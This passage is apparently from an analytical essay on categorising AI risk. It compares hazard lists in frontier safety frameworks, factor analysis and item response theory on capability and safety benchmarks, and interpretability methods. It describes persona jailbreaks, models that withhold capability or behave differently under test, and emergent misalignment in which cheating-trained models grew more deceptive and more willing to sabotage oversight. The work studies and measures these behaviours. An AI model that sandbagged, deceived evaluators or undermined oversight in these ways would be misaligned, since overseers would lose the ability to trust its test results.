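Other developers have chosen similar categories, including Google DeepMind in its *Frontier Safety Framework*, revised in September 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The EU's Code of Practice names four risks that every signatory must assess. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act first defines a catastrophic risk by the size of the harm, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It then lists the kinds of AI behaviour that count.

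| List | Chemical and biological weapons | Cyberattack | Automated AI research | Loss of control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Yes, known and novel | No | Yes | Yes, for AI in high-stakes settings | No |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Under study | No |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Yes, plus nuclear and radiological | Yes | Yes | Yes, provisionally | Yes |
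| EU Code | Yes, plus nuclear and radiological | Yes | Not as a separate risk | Yes | Yes |
| California law | Yes, plus nuclear and radiological | Yes, if the AI acts without meaningful human oversight | No | Yes | No |

Chemical and biological weapons appear on every list, and cyberattack and loss of control appear on most. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the lists drew on others and so do not confirm them independently. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, frameworks written by companies served as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU.

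A company may still address a danger where the table shows a gap. Anthropic, for example, also tests for cyberattack and manipulation, but it sets the thresholds for them in a separate document that it wrote to comply with the law.

### Arguments for sorting tests by hazard

Defenders of risk categories argue first that test scores, as already noted, leave out the outside conditions on which harm depends. If every DNA supplier adopted much stricter screening next year, a model would become less dangerous even though its scores stayed the same. Correlations between scores also do not show how severe a harm would be. Predicting how a gene-therapy virus assembles is useful medical work, and a model that does it well probably does well at many other tasks in protein science. A test of this skill belongs in a weapons evaluation only because experts know that the skill could also contribute to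 an attack.

This argument is decisive against any scheme without threat models, but weaker against one that keeps them and changes only how abilities are measured. Experts could define the harm and the actor while evaluators measure the relevant abilities on dimensions that apply to several hazards.

Developers also build many of their safeguards for one hazard at a time. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because people with harmful aims can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. People in other fields could still use the model. Anthropic set different limits for cybersecurity, where Fable 5.1 lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities but blocks riskier work. Organisations that need fewer restrictions apply through separate programmes for the life sciences and for cybersecurity,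 according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Engineers could not use a high score for general technical ability to decide which of these queries to block.

A threat model can also show which protections a developer can do without. In May 2025 Anthropic decided that its security standard at the time did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. The weapons threat it considered required many people to have unguarded access. A universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests, was more likely than theft to give them that access.

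Other protections guard against several hazards. Anthropic recommends roughly the same level of security against theft for models that could help create novel weapons and for models that could automate AI research. The argument from safeguards is therefore strongest for filters and access rules.

Finally, a named category makes it easier to hold someone responsible. Anthropic promises to publish a report every three to six months, assessing the remaining risk for each threat model and discussing whether its models have crossed the thresholds. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must approve each report. In California, a large developer that breaks its published framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

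Risk categories have already led companies to disclose uncomfortable facts. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports an eleven-month lapse that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. Outsiders could recognise the lapse as a failure because Anthropic had promised a specific safeguard against a specific harm. If a model had instead scored high on an unnamed factor, they would find it harder to say what the company had failed to do.

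This kind of accountability is limited because the companies write most of the promises themselves. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

### The objection that the lists are contingent

Critics can point out that a different group of experts, or the same group a year later, might have chosen other categories. OpenAI's treatment of persuasion is the clearest example. In its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI tracked cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. Persuasion was still on the list in OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025), published that February. OpenAI had removed it by April, saying it would address persuasion through its usage rules and by monitoring for misuse.

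OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that a risk on the new list should be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. A capability has to meet all five criteria, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes. A slow campaign to change public opinion could be severe and still fail the last one. The measurability criterion is harder to defend, because it makes the list depend on which tests exist. OpenAI partly addresses this with a second list of research categories for risks it does not yet understand well. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, still complained that the company was downgrading and excluding key risk areas.

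Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own. The new category covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The two companies made opposite decisions even though they could consult largely the same published research.

Manipulation has since returned to OpenAI's documents. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets its legal obligations, lists harmful manipulation beside cybersecurity, weapons and loss of control. The EU Code is the likely reason, since California's law does not mention manipulation. The return loosely resembles psychiatry's planned revival of something like DSM-IV's axes.

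One company may even use different lists for different purposes. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) sorts actual misuse into seven areas, including surveillance, scams and conventional weapons, none of which has a threshold in the company's scaling policy. This difference is sensible because the policy deals only with catastrophes, but it means that the categories reflect a document's purpose as well as what models can do.

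Applying the categories also involves judgements about general capability. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities partly because it is "generally more capable" than earlier models that were treated the same way. The specific evidence showed little change. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the virology questions, compared with 0.59 for Mythos 5, and biology red-teamers who had tried both models rated the new one as equal or lower. Anthropic also acknowledges that its automated tests may miss the risk from general improvements that make biological research more productive. Supporters of dimensions can fairly say that Anthropic is already using one informally. But this inference is cautious, because if it is wrong, Anthropic applies safeguards it did not need.

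Defenders of categories reply that experts improve a scheme by revising it. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, included a threshold for models that could replicate and adapt on their own. A year later Anthropic concluded that these abilities, at the level it had originally considered, did not require stronger safeguards, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompts further testing. In 2025 it added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. It also gave up a plan to define each level in advance, because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Anthropic published its reason for each change, so outsiders could dispute it.

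The reply is convincing when new evidence or a better threat model prompts the change. It is less convincing for persuasion, where OpenAI and Google DeepMind drew opposite lessons in the same year. Outsiders may also find it hard to tell whether a revision improves a category or merely suits the company. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026 to "better track the threat model of concern", and weeks later it reported that Mythos 5 was a much less clear case than earlier models. The timing does not show that the company changed the threshold to suit the model, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) devotes a section to the change. Anthropic could make such revisions easier to check by judging the next model under both the old and new wording.

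## The case for dimensions extracted from test scores

Supporters of extracted dimensions start with test results instead of harms. They give many models the same tests and look for a few underlying abilities that could explain why some models score higher than others.

### From a table of scores to a factor

Factor analysis begins with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each test. The analyst rescales every column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then calculates the correlation between each pair of columns. Forty-four tests give 946 correlations, which is too many to take in at once, so the analyst looks for a small number of factors that could have produced them.

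The statistical model is the one behind HiTOP, with test scores in place of symptoms. For several tests and several factors it becomes

x = Λθ + ε

Here x is the list of one AI model's test scores, and θ is the list of the model's positions on the factors. Λ is a table of loadings, with a row for each test and a column for each factor, and ε is the part of each score that the factors don't explain.

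Suppose three tests have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on a single factor. As with symptoms, multiplying the loadings of each pair gives the implied correlations: 0.72 between the first and second tests, 0.63 between the first and third, and 0.56 between the second and third. Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variance that the factor explains, which is 81% for the first test and 49% for the third. The rest is specific to the test or random error.

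The analyst works backwards from the correlations to the loadings. For the first test, 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, and the square root of 0.81 is 0.9. Three tests that correlate positively nearly always have a solution like this, so a good fit to three tests is no evidence of a single factor. A fourth test makes the single-factor explanation testable, because four loadings then have to reproduce six correlations. If the fourth test correlates with the first at 0.54, its loading must be 0.6, and it should correlate with the other two at 0.48 and 0.42. If it doesn't, the analyst probably needs another factor.

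Deciding how many factors to keep takes some judgement, since every extra factor improves the fit a little. In parallel analysis, a common method, the analyst fills many tables of the same size as the table of real scores with random numbers, and keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than the corresponding factor in nearly all of the random tables. An older rule is to keep any factor that explains more variance than a single test contributes. Analysts also check how closely the factors reproduce the observed correlations. These methods can lead to different numbers of factors for the same data.

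With two or more factors, different sets of loadings can also fit the same correlations equally well. In the earlier invented example, three recall tests and three tests of long independent work correlated at 0.8 within each group and 0.3 between groups. One solution has a general factor on which all six tests load at 0.74, plus a second factor on which the recall tests load at 0.5 and the others at −0.5. Another has a recall factor, with loadings of 0.88 for the recall tests and 0.17 for the others, and an independent-work factor with the reverse pattern. Both imply the same correlations, because the second solution is the first with its axes turned by 45 degrees, a step called rotation. Analysts usually prefer a solution in which each test loads strongly on one factor and weakly on the rest, because it is easier to interpret. But one analyst could report a general ability and another could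 report two separate abilities, and the test scores would give no reason to choose between them.

The last step is to name the factors, usually by asking what the tests with the highest loadings have in common. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) had two language models suggest the names. The names affect how readers interpret the factors, though not the calculations. A data-driven scheme therefore still depends on human judgement, both to choose the tests and to name the factors.

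### From single items to a common scale

Factor analysis usually starts from whole-test scores. Item response theory starts from the individual items and uses the formula given earlier for the chance that a model succeeds on one of them:

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

On an item with a sharpness a of 1.5 and a difficulty b of 1, a model with an ability θ of 0 has a σ(−1.5), or 0.18, chance of success. The chance rises to 0.50 at an ability of 1, which matches the item's difficulty, and to 0.82 at an ability of 2. For a blunter item of the same difficulty, with a = 0.3, the chances at those three abilities would be 0.43, 0.50 and 0.57, so success on it would reveal little about which model is stronger.

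A program estimates the abilities and the item parameters together, adjusting them until the predicted chances of success match the observed successes and failures as closely as possible. Evaluators can then compare two models that answered different questions. Raw percentages would not allow this, because one model might have had easier questions.

The formula also shows which items are most informative. The information an item provides about a model is a²P(1 − P), which is greatest when the model has an even chance of success. For the sharp item above, the maximum is 2.25 × 0.25, or 0.56. For the blunt one it is 0.02, so 25 blunt items provide as much information as one sharp item. In an adaptive test, a program estimates the model's ability after each answer and chooses the most informative next item for that level.

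Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) relies on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and each model has a single capability score. A program chooses the numbers that make the formula best predict the models' benchmark results. Easy benchmarks can't separate new models and hard ones can't separate old models, but benchmarks of intermediate difficulty link the two groups, so the index can compare models released years apart. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130, GPT-5 at 150, and every other score relative to those two. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index.

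Epoch AI's researchers used the index to test whether progress had sped up. Two straight lines predicted later results best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The researchers found the same pattern in a mathematics index, built with the item formula above, and in the length of tasks that models can complete. They found no acceleration in a fourth measure, based on unusual machine learning problems that a model must solve in five attempts without outside tools, and a single number summarising progress would have hidden this exception.

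### One general ability or several

Researchers have looked for factors in general capability tests since 2023, and have found anywhere from one to eight. An early paper, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and three factors explained 82% of the variance. The researchers called these factors comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text) and reasoning. Models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on reasoning and lower on language modelling, which is a good reason to keep those two separate. The number of factors is less certain, because the three-factor solution scored 0.70 on a standard measure of fit, where 0.95 is the usual minimum.

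Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample. They began with 3,862 models from a public repository and removed near-copies until 591 remained. Across 12 tests, they found a strong general factor, which explained about 66% of the variance, and a smaller factor for knowledge and reading. The general factor in human intelligence tests typically explains 40% to 50%, so one dimension accounted for a larger share of the differences among these models than it typically does among people. Larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models, with looser rules for removing near-copies, gave very similar results. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the factor reflects something like intelligence or only how much the models have learned.

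*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) uses principal component analysis to predict what models can do. This method, which is related to factor analysis, finds the directions in which models differ most but does not separate shared variation from variation specific to one test. The paper proposes that a few components connect the computing power used in training with more complex abilities, and that families of models differ only in how efficiently they turn computing power into capability. Researchers could then forecast a new ability using public models from many families, without training a series of models for the purpose.

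Maimon and colleagues found the most factors. They ran 60 models on 44 benchmarks, from sentiment classification to graduate-level science, and kept eight factors, including long-document comprehension and specialised domain knowledge. All eight reappeared with little change when the researchers removed a random 30% of the models. Some of the factors are weak, though. The highest loading on "social and ethical judgment" is only 0.38, so that factor explains about 14% of the variance in the test most closely related to it.

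Maimon and colleagues also compared their factors with human preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. For the 13 models in both datasets, the average of the eight factor scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the Arena ratings. A plain average of the benchmark scores did better, at about 0.86, so the factor analysis gave no advantage in predicting people's preferences. The researchers argue that the higher figure comes from a few benchmarks that resemble the Arena's questions.

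*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) again reports a single factor, based on the results of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported one factor, which explained 75% of the variance. Every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on it, so the factor alone implies a correlation of at least 0.58 between any two benchmarks.

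These results conflict less than they seem to. A factor can appear only if several tests share something the others lack. Maimon and colleagues had 44 varied tests, enough for small groups to form, while the ten benchmarks in the 2026 analysis were all standard measures of advanced capability. Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten models on puzzles adapted from neuropsychology. Scores on visual pattern puzzles were almost unrelated to the average of the standard benchmarks (a correlation of 0.09), but they closely tracked scores on another abstract puzzle benchmark in the six models with results on both. If evaluators included more tests of that kind, a second factor might well appear. The number of factors therefore depends on the tests as well as the models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that Burnell's comprehension factor correlated at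 0.70 with the logarithm of model size, so size may also account for part of any general factor.

### Factors in safety tests

Scores on many tests labelled as safety tests follow general capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, the first principal component of 12 ordinary benchmarks. They then compared each safety benchmark's ranking of the models with the ranking by capability, and about half matched closely. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, correlated with capability at 0.81, while the ordinary capability benchmarks correlated with one another at only 0.68 on average. A developer could therefore raise its TruthfulQA score by building a more capable model and present the result as progress on safety.

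Other safety benchmarks measured something separate from capability. Resistance to jailbreaks had a weak negative correlation with capability, and more capable chat models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Ren and colleagues concluded that arguments about what a test should measure are a poor guide to what it does measure, and that developers of new safety tests should report how scores correlate with capability.

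Ren and colleagues' most relevant result concerns the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. Accuracy correlated with general capability at 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for cybersecurity. (They print these figures as negative because they count hazardous knowledge as a lack of safety.) If general capability were the only link between the subjects, the biology and cybersecurity rankings would correlate at about 0.75 (0.88 × 0.86). The models therefore ranked in largely the same order on all three subjects. However, the questions test knowledge, so the result may not hold for laboratory planning or a real intrusion.

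Refusal benchmarks record only whether a model declines a harmful request, so they measure behavior rather than dangerous capability. The largest factor analysis of safety tests mainly covers this kind of behavior, so it is evidence about how well the method works but not about how dangerous capabilities are structured.

For that analysis, in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected 192 models' answers to 5,255 items from eight benchmarks. They fitted the item formula to each benchmark separately, counting a safe response as a success, which gave every model a score on each benchmark. They then ran a factor analysis on the scores of the 134 models with complete results. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The researchers used the three-factor solution, but they consider only the finding of at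 least two factors robust.

| Benchmark | Label | How answers are scored | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Harm refusal | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Harm refusal | Fine-tuned language model | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Harm refusal | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Over-refusal | Language model | Refusal strictness (reversed) |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | Similarity to reference answers | Truthfulness |
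| Do-Not-Answer | Harm refusal | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Harm refusal | Matching of set phrases | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Contextual harm | Matching of set phrases | Contextual harm |

OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless requests that look harmful, and a model scores by answering them. Suppose a cautious model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests and 60 of 100 harmless ones. It scores 95 on harm refusal and 40 on OR-Bench-Hard. A more permissive model that refuses 60 of the harmful requests and 10 of the harmless ones scores 60 and 90. Greater caution raises one score and lowers the other, so the two tests load in opposite directions. A model that was better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones would score higher on both. The correlations, between −0.67 and −0.77, therefore suggest that these models differ more in how readily they refuse than in how well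 they judge what to refuse.

An average of such tests is hard to interpret because the opposing scores partly cancel out. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores before averaging them with those from HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. This raised the rank correlation between a 25-item short test and the full average from 0.79 to 0.96. However, this average measures strictness, and a stricter model is not always better.

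Do-Not-Answer is the clearest case of a benchmark whose label doesn't match the data. It was designed to test whether models refuse harmful requests, but it grouped with TruthfulQA on a truthfulness factor that was almost unrelated to refusal strictness (0.01). This is probably because some of its questions rest on false or misleading claims, and a model can answer acceptably by correcting the claim instead of refusing. That would reward the same skill as TruthfulQA. The grouping is fairly loose, since the two benchmarks correlate at only 0.52.

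The third factor is the least convincing. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only benchmarks in the set scored by searching answers for fixed phrases. They may have grouped together because of this scoring method and not because both concern harm in context. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say their factor names summarize the loadings and still need validation.

Earlier in the year, Petrova and Burden had found only one factor in *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026). They tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, such as admitting errors, resisting manipulation and accepting shutdown, and a language model scored each response from 1 to 5. The first principal component explained 60.2% of the variance and the second only 7.8%. Thirty-six of the 37 behaviours loaded positively on the first component, with strategic deception highest at 0.96. The exception was self-preservation, at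 −0.11. Petrova and Burden suggest that self-preservation may conflict with the other behaviours, but with 24 models a loading that small is hard to distinguish from zero.

The difference from the three-factor result may come from the scoring. In Petrova and Burden's test, the top score required a response to be helpful as well as appropriate, so a model could not do well by refusing everything. That removes much of the trade-off that produced the strictness factor. A single judge model also scored nearly everything, and if it favoured the style of certain models, it would have raised all their scores together. The sample is also small, with fewer models than behaviours.

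Petrova and Burden also checked whether their alignment factor simply measured capability. Across the 19 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the two correlated at 0.72, so they share about half their variance. *PropensityBench*, by contrast, found that capability was largely unrelated to safe behaviour under pressure. Developers may also apply similar training to all 37 behaviours at once, which could produce a general factor even if the behaviours share no mechanism inside the model.

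### Misleading labels, duplicate tests and shorter tests

Supporters of extracted dimensions can argue from these studies that expert labels are unreliable even for simple tests. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short scene. Burnell and colleagues labelled it a test of domain knowledge, while Ilić and Gignac used it as a test of fluid reasoning. In Burnell's data it loaded at 0.88 on comprehension and at about zero on reasoning. Maimon and colleagues found that two tests of whether one sentence follows from another loaded on different factors. They also found that a summarisation test and a mathematics test loaded on the same factor, perhaps because both reward exactness. If experts can mislabel a test of everyday scenes, they could also be wrong to group two tests because both involve computer security.

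The argument is a good reason to check labels, but it doesn't show that the factor names are better. The name "Exactness" is also a guess, which the researchers made after seeing the results, and the mathematics test loaded on that factor at only 0.49.

Duplicate tests are easier to demonstrate. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, so including both in a safety average counts much the same behaviour twice. Maimon and colleagues looked for duplicates by removing each benchmark in turn and measuring how well the others predicted its scores and how much the factors changed. Two sentiment tests and HellaSwag added almost nothing. TruthfulQA and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, were among those that added the most. An evaluator with a limited budget could drop the sentiment tests and HellaSwag and spend the money on testing abilities that no existing test covers.

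Dropping a test loses information, even when its scores correlate highly with those of another test. With a correlation of 0.89, predicting a model's score on one test from its score on the other gives a typical error of 0.46 standard deviations. That error is unlikely to matter when ranking a hundred models, but it could matter a great deal for one model close to a threshold. A developer could also train a model in a way that breaks the correlation, as in the earlier virology example.

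Item response theory can greatly reduce the number of test items needed to rank models. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) applied adaptive testing to six safety benchmarks. On AIR-Bench, which has 5,694 items, six items chosen for each model gave nearly the same ranking as the full benchmark, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.73 for six random items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built three fixed tests of 25 items, one for each of their factors. Together, the tests contain less than 2% of the original items, and they reproduced the models' rankings at 0.94, 0.83 and 0.89. Maimon and colleagues took a similar approach with whole benchmarks, estimating a new model's results on all 44 from its scores on 12. The estimates were poor for only one of the 20 models they tried.

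Carefully selected test items do not always work better than random ones. In Spagliardi's study, random items did as well as selected ones on HarmBench and eventually did better on SafetyBench. Selection also had only a small advantage on the biology section of WMDP, the only one of the six benchmarks that measures hazardous knowledge. An adaptive test needed 78 of its 1,273 items to reach a rank correlation of 0.90, while 78 random items reached 0.86. Most of the saving there came from the benchmark's length. The fitted item difficulties also apply only to the group of models used to estimate them, so evaluators would have to keep updating them.

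Short tests would be most useful for checks developers want to repeat often, such as after each stage of training. They can't yet replace the more expensive evaluations, because fitting the formula takes results from dozens of models. Spagliardi and colleagues had 29 for the biology questions, and an exercise like Anthropic's crop-disease trial is far too costly to repeat with that many.

Item response theory can also help detect a model that behaves differently because it is being tested. Suppose a model has an ability of 1 and faces two items with a sharpness of 1.5, an easy one with a difficulty of −1 and a hard one with a difficulty of 2. The chance that it passes the easy item and fails the hard one is 0.95 × 0.82, or 0.78. The chance that it fails the easy item and passes the hard one is 0.05 × 0.18, or less than 0.01. Many results of this second kind suggest that the model isn't responding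 normally, even if its total score looks ordinary.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this on HarmBench by instructing models to be extremely cautious, either throughout the test or only on certain items. When set to flag 10% of normal models by mistake, the method caught at least 80% of the models that were cautious only on certain items. It caught only about a third of those that were cautious throughout, because their answers looked like those of a consistently stricter model. A comparison with each model's earlier ability score caught most of the rest, and the two checks together detected at least 94% of cases. However, these models were following a simple instruction to appear safer. A model trained to hide its knowledge of biology could choose its mistakes more carefully, by failing the hardest questions first.

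## The case for dimensions read from model internals

A model that chose its mistakes carefully enough could pass any statistical check on its answers. Some researchers therefore look for dimensions in the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. If a model withholds knowledge or behaves unusually well during a test, these numbers may still differ from those of a model that does neither.

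### How researchers find an internal direction

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word the model processes. In the contrast method, researchers collect some texts in which the model shows a trait and others in which it doesn't. They average the activations over each set and subtract one average from the other to get the direction for that trait.

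Suppose a model's activations were lists of three numbers rather than thousands, and that they averaged (4, 1, 3) when the model flatters its users and (1, 1, 2) when it doesn't. The direction for flattery is the difference, (3, 0, 1). To score an answer, researchers multiply each of its activations by the matching number in the direction and add up the results. The average flattering answer scores 15 and the average plain one scores 5. A new answer with activations of (2, 5, 1) scores 7, which is a fifth of the way from the plain average to the flattering one.

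That score shows only that a pattern accompanies flattery. The pattern might track something else that the flattering texts share, such as exclamation marks. To find out whether it affects behaviour, researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations while it writes. Adding half of (3, 0, 1) would raise the new answer's score from 7 to 12. If the model flatters more when researchers add the direction and less when they subtract it, the direction probably helps to produce the behaviour. Factor analysts have no comparable experiment, because they can't increase a model's "recall" factor and see which test scores rise.

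The contrast method finds only the traits that researchers thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of traits. It is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large stock of fixed directions, called features, using only a few at a time:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here h is the list of activations, b is a constant, each d is the direction of one feature, and each a is how active that feature is. Nearly all the a's are zero for any given word. The formula resembles the one for factor analysis, but a sparse autoencoder can find millions of features in a single model. People then label a feature, often with another AI model's help, by reading the texts that activate it most.

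### The assistant axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used contrasts to study the character that chatbots adopt by default. They worked with three open-weight models (Gemma, Qwen and Llama), which anyone can download to inspect their activations. Each model played 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. For each role, it answered 240 questions under each of five sets of instructions, giving 1,200 answers. The researchers used another AI model to discard out-of-character answers, then averaged the activations for each role.

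They then applied principal component analysis to these averages. In all three models, the roles differed most along a dimension running from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professional ones, such as reviewers and consultants. The ordinary assistant lay very close to the professional end. The researchers defined the assistant axis by subtracting the average for all the roles from the average for the ordinary assistant.

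Steering showed that the axis affects safety. Jailbreaks that told a model to adopt a harmful persona produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kind of question without a jailbreak. Pushing the models towards the assistant end significantly reduced the harmful answers. Lu and colleagues also tried a gentler intervention, which changes the activations only when a model moves too far from the assistant:

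h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's score on it, and τ is the lowest score allowed. If τ is 5 and the score is 3, the formula adds 2v to raise the score to 5. If the score is 6, nothing changes. Applying the formula to several layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of general ability.

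A model's position on the axis also partly predicted its later behaviour. Its score on the first answer in a conversation had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with how often it answered a harmful question in the next turn. Even the higher figure leaves almost three quarters of the variation unexplained. For example, the angel and demon roles lie about equally far from the assistant, but a model playing a demon gives more harmful answers. A low score is therefore a reason to look more closely, but a poor measure of danger by itself.

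### A warning that came before the test scores

Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong advice about car maintenance, can make it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for its cause inside OpenAI's GPT-4o.

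Their sparse autoencoder had 2.1 million features. They measured each feature's average activity on 44 test questions before and after the bad training, and kept the 1,000 or so features whose activity had risen most. They then steered the model with each one and narrowed the list to the ten that most strongly controlled malicious answers. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in the badly trained versions. The change in its activity separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one.

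The finding doesn't seem to be limited to GPT-4o. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open-weight models and found that bad training amplified features for deception, manipulation, sarcasm and jailbreak personas. Steering with single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and brought the rate of such answers in misaligned models back to nearly normal.

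Wang and colleagues also varied the share of bad examples in the training data. At 5% bad data, the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active, while the score on the misalignment test was still 0%. Malicious answers appeared when the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature therefore gave an early warning about the data. It's less clear that the model trained on 5% bad data was dangerous, since it gave no malicious answers on the test.

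Another result is better evidence that internals can reveal what a test misses. A model trained to cheat on coding problems also scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but its toxic persona feature was more active than before the training. Other tests showed that such training had made models more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

### Little evidence yet about dangerous capabilities

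All of these studies concern propensities. Most thresholds concern capabilities, and researchers have published little that measures those from internals.

Many studies of model internals use probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. In *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), probes on one eight-billion-parameter model detected harmful content with F1 scores of 83% to 99% on three benchmarks. But a probe can detect that a request concerns a weapon even when the model couldn't help build one.

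*DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring hazardous knowledge. The researchers made two versions of each of several small Qwen models, with up to seven billion parameters. One version received only safety training, while the other was trained on 1,000 harmful answers before receiving the same safety training. Both versions resisted nearly all the harmful requests in a standard test. The researchers translated the models' activations at several points in each answer into the 20 closest vocabulary entries. A judge that didn't know which version it was reading counted the entries that named a harmful goal or a means of achieving it.

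At every model size, the version with the harmful history produced more of these entries on average. That version also relapsed faster at first when both then received more harmful training. The differences in the readings were small, though, averaging at most 0.106 entries per list of 20, or about one extra entry in every nine lists. An entry such as "phishing" also shows only that the concept is accessible inside the model, not that the model could run a phishing campaign.

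Internals may be more useful for uncovering a capability that a model is withholding. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a preliminary experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly. When the researchers added a statement that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. They then steered against a single feature linked to refusal, and accuracy rose to 93%. An evaluator who saw only the 48.1% could have concluded that the model didn't know the answers.

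The capability score in that experiment still came from an ordinary test. The internal feature was used only to remove an obstacle to testing, much as developers remove safeguards from a model before testing it. On present evidence, removing such obstacles is the most practical way for internals to contribute to a capability threshold.

### Betting on causes

The main argument for using internals is that the causes of a behaviour should predict it in new settings better than test scores do. A developer can train a model to pass a particular test without changing whatever produces the bad behaviour elsewhere. A test score is also a good forecast only if the new setting resembles the test, and resemblance can be a poor guide, as emergent misalignment shows. Training GPT-4o on bad car-maintenance advice changed its answers to questions about ruling the world. Few experts would have grouped these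 topics together, but an internal feature links them.

Psychiatry tried a similar approach with RDoC, the framework that NIMH created in 2010 to study mental illness through brain and behaviour. Its founders hoped it would eventually lead to a classification based on genetics and neuroscience, but the researchers who run it have since narrowed that aim. *Revisiting the seven pillars of RDoC* (Morris, Sanislow and colleagues, 2022) presents it as a source of research that could inform future diagnostic manuals, and accepts that existing diagnoses remain the standard for clinical use. According to *RDoC more than a decade later*, a commentary in Psychiatry at the Margins, the researchers have also begun to play down the framework's central table of functions and measures. They found the table extremely hard to keep up to date and feared it would become another prescriptive system.

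RDoC has had more success in changing how scientists work than in changing clinical practice. According to NIMH's *Revolutionizing the Study of Mental Disorders*, researchers around the world have adopted RDoC's principles. AI researchers can experiment more freely than psychiatrists, but RDoC's record in the clinic is still a reason not to assume that a better understanding of causes will quickly produce a usable classification.

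### Experts' categories return

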